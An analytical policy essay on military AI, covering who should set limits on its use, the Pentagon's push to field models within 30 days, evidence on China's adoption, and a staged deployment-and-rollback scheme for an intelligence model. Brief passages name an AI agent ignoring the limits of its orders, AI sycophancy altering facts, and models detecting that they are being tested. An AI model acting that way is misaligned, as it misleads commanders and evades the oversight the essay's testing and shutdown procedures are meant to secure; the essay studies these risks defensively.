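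OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within days of Anthropic's refusal. OpenAI said it accepted use for all lawful purposes, but that the contract rules out mass domestic surveillance and independently directing autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. These limits resemble Anthropic's, but if the Pentagon relaxed Directive 3000.09, the weapons limit would loosen without any change to the contract. OpenAI also said that it kept control of its own safety filters. Those filters could also block uses the Pentagon considers lawful, so technical restrictions alone can't explain why the government treated the two companies differently.

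### Who should set the limits?

A vendor has the best claim to set limits when the problem is performance. It knows more than its customers about how its model fails, and it no more usurps command by stating those limits than an engine maker does by stating the temperature above which an engine is unsafe. Vendors can also set limits before the law does. But a vendor's moral limits bind only its own product, and a government that dislikes them can buy from a competitor or run a model that anyone may download. Voters didn't choose the company's owners, who could use the same power to cut off an operation for bad reasons. A company is entitled to refuse to take part in mass surveillance, but its refusal can't serve as the country's rule.

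The executive answers to voters, sees secret intelligence and can change a rule in a day, so it has a strong claim to decide how forces fight within the law. But it also wants to buy the AI tools, and it can relax its own limits in classified documents. The nuclear rule that one president adopted in 2024 lasted less than two years.

Commanders know the conditions in which a system will run. Hepworth and colleagues want to replace the idea of meaningful human *control*, which they think implies micromanaging each machine, with meaningful human *command*. Their proposal builds on mission command, in which a leader sets the purpose, the constraints and the acceptable risk, and trusts subordinates to work out the rest. It suits narrow limits, such as switching off a detector in fog or restricting a drone to one valley. It works less well for decisions closed to AI on principle, because a commander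 under attack has the strongest reasons to make an exception. It also depends on subordinates understanding what the commander intended, and AI systems may follow an order literally instead.

Legislatures are the right bodies to set limits that should hold however good AI systems become. They are slow, and they know less about the technology than vendors and less about the battlefield than commanders, but their laws are public, bind whichever company wins the contract, and stay in force until legislators vote to change them. Legislatures are especially suited to setting rules on domestic surveillance, where the executive would otherwise set the limits on its own power over the voters who are supposed to hold it to account.

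These roles are compatible if each body may tighten but not loosen the limits set above it. Congress could forbid automated nuclear launches and mass surveillance by AI. The Pentagon could add thresholds for weapons, a vendor could declare conditions in which its model is unreliable, and a commander could restrict use further for a particular operation. Vendors could still withdraw, as long as they said so before a force came to depend on them.

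Such laws would also have changed the argument between Hegseth and Amodei. If Congress had clearly prohibited both of the uses that Anthropic objected to, a contract for all lawful uses would have excluded them, and the company could have accepted the Pentagon's wording without giving up either limit.

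## Should a force field AI early or wait for proof?

Laws can bar AI from some decisions. For the rest, a force has to decide how much proof to wait for. The longer it waits, the longer staff have to use slower or less accurate methods.

### The Pentagon's case for speed

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth argued against waiting in his memo of 9 January 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). He describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins", because the force that learns faster gets further ahead. He wants operators to get new tools quickly, report problems within days and receive updates faster than the enemy can adapt. He has a serious point about testing, because an enemy who changes tactics every few weeks can make a year-long trial obsolete before it ends, whereas soldiers in the field see how a system copes with the latest tactics.

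Hegseth concludes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." He doesn't define imperfect alignment or estimate either risk. That term could cover a chatbot that flatters its users or an agent that ignores the limits of its orders, and his judgement is much easier to accept for the chatbot.

Two instructions put the judgement into practice. The chief digital and AI officer must get the newest models to users within 30 days of their public release, and the department will treat this as a primary criterion when it buys models. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth lists test and evaluation among the "blockers", along with contracting and permission to run software on military networks. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he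 said the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks". Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's own policy, so the board may be able to waive even the directive's testing rules, though Hegseth doesn't mention the directive.

The Decoder reports that in July 2026 the Navy adopted the same judgement about imperfect alignment in its own strategy. The strategy's key measure is Mean Time to Effect, the time between capturing new data and producing a military response. A quick but wrong response would score well if this were the only measure. MeriTalk's *Navy Strategy Outlines Roadmap to Weaponize Data, AI* lists five stages in the Navy's cycle for turning data into action, the last of which includes both testing an effect and using it.

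The Navy also plans to set up an AI War Council by the end of December 2026 to "pre-authorize wartime modifications" to the rules on deploying AI, according to DefenseScoop's *SECNAV Hung Cao unveils plan for Navy* (2026). This could be a good idea, because officers can decide more calmly in peacetime which checks they would drop in a war.

### How fast is China adopting military AI?

The race argument depends on how quickly rivals put AI into service. Public evidence mostly shows what China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), wants to buy. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The Decoder takes these requests as evidence that Beijing is testing AI for jobs such as ship tracking and target acquisition, but they show only that the PLA wanted such systems.

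Contract awards are better evidence. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* counts 2,857 AI-related awards to 1,560 organisations in the same two years. More than three-quarters of those organisations won only one, which may mean the PLA was running many small trials. An award doesn't show that the product worked or that a unit received it.

Newer reports have similar limits. *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) reports that two committees of the US House of Representatives found that the PLA had sought servers able to run the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen for a command system. A purchase request alone cannot show that the PLA uses AI for cyber drills, as the headline states. Baptista (2026), in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, reports that Chinese researchers used models from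 OpenAI and Anthropic to train defence systems. If so, China may gain some of the benefit of an American lead in models.

Chinese military writers also worry about adopting AI too fast. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched the PLA's official newspaper for articles insisting that a human commander keeps final authority over AI. He found 45 in 2018 and 153 in 2025. Most of that rise reflects growing coverage of AI, since the share of the newspaper's AI articles that made this point rose only from about 5 percent to about 6 percent. In June 2026 the same newspaper called AI's tendency to alter facts to suit its users a "severe threat", according to Liu (2026), in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*. An official newspaper is weak evidence of what units do. Lim also suspects that Xi Jinping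 wants AI partly to make up for commanders he has purged.

Chinese experts have also feared being behind. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* draws on 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022, and many of their authors thought the PLA trailed the US military in fielding AI. Those articles are old, and experts in both countries who want more funding have a reason to describe their own side as behind.

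The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* puts the gap between the best American models and Chinese ones that anyone can download at roughly three to seven months, but explains that armed forces take years to absorb AI. This supports starting early on data, training and links to command systems. It supports a 30-day target for new models much less, because a month's delay matters little if staff need two years to learn to use a model well. Hegseth himself writes that the United States has a lead in integrating AI, which should leave some time for testing.

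### The case for proof first

In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Courtney (2026), a US Navy officer, shares Kane and Chaudhry's fear that operators will reject AI systems if too little testing leaves them unable to tell when to trust the systems. Courtney lists such rejected programmes among the drawbacks of the present approach.

Neither gives an example, and the Minab strike points to the opposite danger, since some staff apparently relied on Maven to catch stale intelligence. Without good test results, people may avoid a tool that works or rely on one that doesn't.

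Early reliance is also hard to undo. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*, reports that defence leaders suddenly realised how indispensable Anthropic had become and saw the risk of losing access. The Pentagon then allowed 180 days to remove Claude from its systems, six times as long as it allows for bringing in a new model. That dispute was about contract terms, but a force that discovered a dangerous fault in a model would likewise have to keep using it for months or suddenly manage without it.

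Smaller tools can spread even faster. Potomac Officers Club's *Agent Network* relays an unnamed Pentagon source's claim that staff built more than 100,000 AI agents in the five weeks after a tool for making them became available. Reviewing each for ten minutes would take almost 17,000 hours. Most are probably harmless, but without reviewing them, a force can't know which of its routines now depend on a bad one.

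Kane and Chaudhry add that in May 2026 the Pentagon raised the number of AI companies cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight without a matching increase in evaluation staff or facilities.

### The July demonstrations

Hegseth's strategy includes seven "pace-setting projects" meant to show what speed could achieve. Each had six months, until 9 July 2026, to give a first demonstration with its intended users. In August, Kane and Chaudhry wrote that the department had missed this deadline and had not commented on the projects' status.

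The claim about silence seems too strong. In June the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a project in which AI agents will offer options to commanders. ExecutiveGov reports that a few weeks earlier it had chosen 25 companies for Crucible 2, a demonstration in its drone-swarm project. Potomac Officers Club reports that Crucible 2 was due in Florida in June, and that troops there had sent four small drones towards a column of inflatable tanks in January. GenAI.mil, another of the seven, already had over a million users.

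But neither outlet reports any results from Crucible 2, and announcing a project doesn't show that it has been demonstrated with users. Kane and Chaudhry appear to be the only public source for the missed deadline, and the Pentagon may have held demonstrations in private. A late demonstration wouldn't prove that the technology had failed, but it would suggest that removing barriers is not enough to make projects fast.

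### What the disagreement turns on

Both sides could accept the same calculation and still disagree about the numbers in it. Suppose a tool that warns convoys of ambushes saves ten lives a month when it works. Testing would take four months, and one such tool in five has a serious flaw that testing would reveal. If the force deploys the tool immediately, it has an 80 percent chance of saving 40 lives in those four months, an average of 32. It also has a 20 percent chance of having a flaw that kills people instead. Waiting is better only if the flaw would kill more than 160 people before anyone corrected it, since 20 percent of 160 is 32.

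A force should probably field an ambush-warning tool early, because a bad warning is unlikely to do much harm. The same reasoning favors waiting for proof before fielding a tool that helps choose strike targets, because a bad recommendation could kill many people. The attack on the school at Minab killed more than 150, whatever part software played in it.

The enemy's pace affects how much harm each month of delay does. If a rival's new drones doubled the number of ambushes, the tool might save 20 lives a month, and the flaw would have to kill more than 320 people to justify waiting. In peacetime neither the tool nor its flaw affects how many people die, which favours practising with it while the tests continue. Hegseth tells his department to weigh risks "as if we were at war", which treats delay to any system as being as harmful in peacetime as in war. He could reply that the war with Iran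 began only seven weeks after he signed the memo, and that forces don't get to choose when they need a tool.

A flaw in an AI system does more harm when staff notice it late or cannot reverse its effects. Hegseth writes of projects in which "failure accelerates learning and improvement". That approach works for a supply order that staff can cancel, but a force can learn from a mistaken strike only after people have died.

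The two sides also disagree about whether testing causes the delay. Courtney points to the authorisation that software needs before it can run on a military network. This is mainly a security check, and it routinely takes three to six months or longer in all three services. The services also don't have to accept each other's evidence. If the Air Force certifies a model that predicts faults in aircraft engines, the Navy's testers start from scratch for ship turbines and don't even have to read the Air Force's results.

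Suppose a model takes 150 days to reach its users, 120 of them for security approval and 30 for tests of accuracy. Dropping the tests would save a fifth of the time. Accepting another service's security approval might save far more while keeping the accuracy tests.

Testing can also prevent later delays. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) suggests that requiring mature technologies could help the Pentagon deliver weapons faster, though it covers weapons in general, not AI specifically. Kane and Chaudhry agree that many of the barriers Hegseth attacked should have been removed sooner, and the Pentagon has promised "rigorous testing" for Agent Network. So the Pentagon could speed up approvals without giving up the tests.

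### One model in four stages

A force can give a model more influence in stages, asking for more evidence at each one, rather than choosing a single moment to let it in. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has said the military is developing procedures for different levels of autonomy depending on the risk, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*.

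Courtney has published a more specific proposal with three tiers. Low-risk office tools, such as document summarisers, would go through a 72-hour automated check. Mission-support tools, such as aids to intelligence analysis, would get a 15-day review if another service had already certified them. Targeting systems and autonomous weapons would need a full assurance case that the services approve jointly.

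The table applies this to one intelligence model. The accountable people and the first stage are suggestions, not part of Courtney's proposal.

| Stage | Evidence needed to enter | Who is accountable | Operator's qualification | Published basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unseen beside staff | Security approval, no way to send output to decision-makers | Head of the test team | Testers know the subject and can judge disputed cases | None |
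| Summarising reports | Rates of false claims and omissions on the unit's own kind of reports | Head of the intelligence section | Can trace each claim to its source | Courtney's first or second tier |
| Ranking targets for review | Better decisions in trials with staff, checks on rejected sites, simulated enemy attacks | Commander who approves targets | Passes a test with planted errors and can work without the model | Courtney's third tier; CSET's 2025 proposal for exams |
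| Acting within limits | A record of staying in scope, timed shutdown drills | Commander who sets the limits | Has practised stopping the model and taking over | Courtney's third tier |

At the first stage, the model receives the same reports as the staff, but its answers go only to testers. Suppose the model and the staff each classify 600 sightings and disagree on 60. Testers investigate those 60 and find that the model was right about 35 and the staff about 25. This result favors the model, but a model no better than the staff would do at least this well about one time in eight. With ten times as many cases and the same proportions, luck would be a very unlikely explanation. Testers should also check a sample of the sightings on which the model and the staff agreed, because both can make the same mistake.

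Running a model on live data without showing staff its output partly answers the case for speed, because the model starts work at once and is tested against the enemy's current decoys. Live data also contains fewer signs that the model could use to detect a test. Small Wars Journal observes that Memorandum 11 assumes speed and safety can be pursued at the same time instead of one after the other, and an unseen run is one way to do that. But it can't show how staff will react to the model's advice, so trials with people still have to come before the ranking stage.

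Courtney puts document summaries in his fastest tier and aids to intelligence analysis in the second, so a summary of intercepted messages could belong in either. If analysts will use it to choose targets, the slower review is safer. The 15-day limit also relies on another service having already done the main work, and Courtney sets no time limit for the first certification.

A model may also be ready to rank some things and not others. Paul Damchik, a technical adviser to Army intelligence, said in November 2026 that automatic target recognition had "really earned its place", but that automated intelligence analysis "doesn't exist today" (Mitchell, 2026, *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today*). He gave no figures for either. Still, a force could reasonably let a model rank vehicle sightings without using it to estimate what an enemy commander intends.

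Courtney would also make simulated enemy attacks mandatory for every AI programme. He points out that neither Congress's security rules nor the Pentagon's testing manual formally includes them in model testing, so a system could pass its performance tests and still be easy to fool.

Courtney's third tier doesn't distinguish between ranking targets and acting on them. At the fourth stage, this intelligence model might send an unarmed drone for another look at a site, inside a set area and with a fixed number of flights a day, and staff can recall the drone. A commander who wanted the model to choose and launch strikes would be asking for an autonomous weapon, and the drone flights would provide very little evidence about whether that weapon was safe.

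### Sending a model back a stage

Courtney wants software that detects when a fielded system's performance drifts, quarterly joint reviews of the pace-setting projects, and a yearly update of every system's assurance case. These checks would reveal problems, but he doesn't specify what should happen to a system's permissions when they do. Rules for moving a model back to tighter permissions would fill that gap.

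After an update, testers should check the new version before users see its rankings. They can run stored cases through both versions and look only at the answers that changed. If 40 of 5,000 answers change, they can check them all in a day or two. The stored cases contain only old decoys, though, so testers should also run the new version on live reports, with its output hidden from users.

When a force moves to a new theatre, it should go back to running the model with its output hidden from decision-makers until testers have local records to judge it by. The model might continue to summarise reports if they are in the same language and format as before, since staff can still check each claim against its source.

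Staff should respond faster to a serious incident, suspending the affected use of the model wherever the same version runs, because other units may have the same fault. They should restore that use only once someone has found the cause and tested the fix. A unit that can't manage without the model was already relying on it too much.

Analysts can get worse at catching errors even if the model doesn't change. Suppose testers plant 20 errors a month and analysts normally catch 70 percent of them. The force could return the model to summarising if analysts catch fewer than ten in any month. A team whose true catch rate was still 70 percent would trigger this rule by chance about once in five years. If the true rate had fallen to 50 percent, the rule would have about a 41 percent chance of detecting the drop within a month and an 80 percent chance within three months. The force should also test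 the staff with the model switched off.

Hegseth's strategy may discourage such tests because exercises that do not "meaningfully incorporate AI" face a review of their funding. A trial in which only half the staff use the model should meet that requirement, but a drill without any AI might not.

The force also has to decide who applies the rules. The Navy wants to push decisions about risk "to the lowest level", according to the Department of the Navy's *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data* (2026). A local commander knows when fog or jamming makes a model unreliable. But if 20 units each see one strange error a month, each commander may dismiss theirs as a fluke, while a central office would see 20 similar errors. Local commanders should therefore be free to restrict the model, and a central office should be able to withdraw it everywhere.

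### A new model every 30 days

The 30-day target leaves little time for retesting. Suppose a supplier releases a new version every two months, and a force wants each version to spend 30 days running with its output hidden from staff, 30 days summarising and 60 days in trials with staff before it ranks targets. Those stages take 120 days, so if each release replaced the last and restarted the tests, no version would ever reach the ranking stage.

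The obvious solution is to keep an older version ranking targets while a newer one qualifies. If the force qualified one version at a time, the model ranking its targets would be between four and eight months old. Hegseth writes that the department can't work with models that are "months or years old", so he would presumably object. His objection would be reasonable if the new version missed five launchers in 100 and the old one missed ten. But nobody knows on the day of release whether the new version is that much better, and a force would find out by running it unseen. If the improvement proved large, commanders could shorten the later trials.

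The 30-day target and the stages are compatible if "deployed" can include an early stage. Within 30 days, the newest model could be on the network, summarising documents for some staff and running unseen in the background for others. Courtney's 72-hour and 15-day tiers would fit within the target, and his third tier has no deadline.

Security approval alone still takes months. Courtney suggests authorising a platform such as GenAI.mil once, instead of every model on it. That would make updates much faster, though it wouldn't test whether a new model's advice was good. The Pentagon has added new models more slowly than Hegseth wanted. In May 2026 Andrew Mapes of the chief digital and AI office said further models for GenAI.mil would arrive within a few months, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). Bringing in a new supplier is harder than updating an existing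 supplier's model, so his timetable doesn't show how quickly updates arrive.

Keeping an older version also depends on the supplier, which may want to retire it and free the computers for its successor. Memorandum 11 gives the government some leverage by requiring suppliers to get approval before switching off or altering a system. The Pentagon could use that requirement to write a minimum support period for each version into its contracts.
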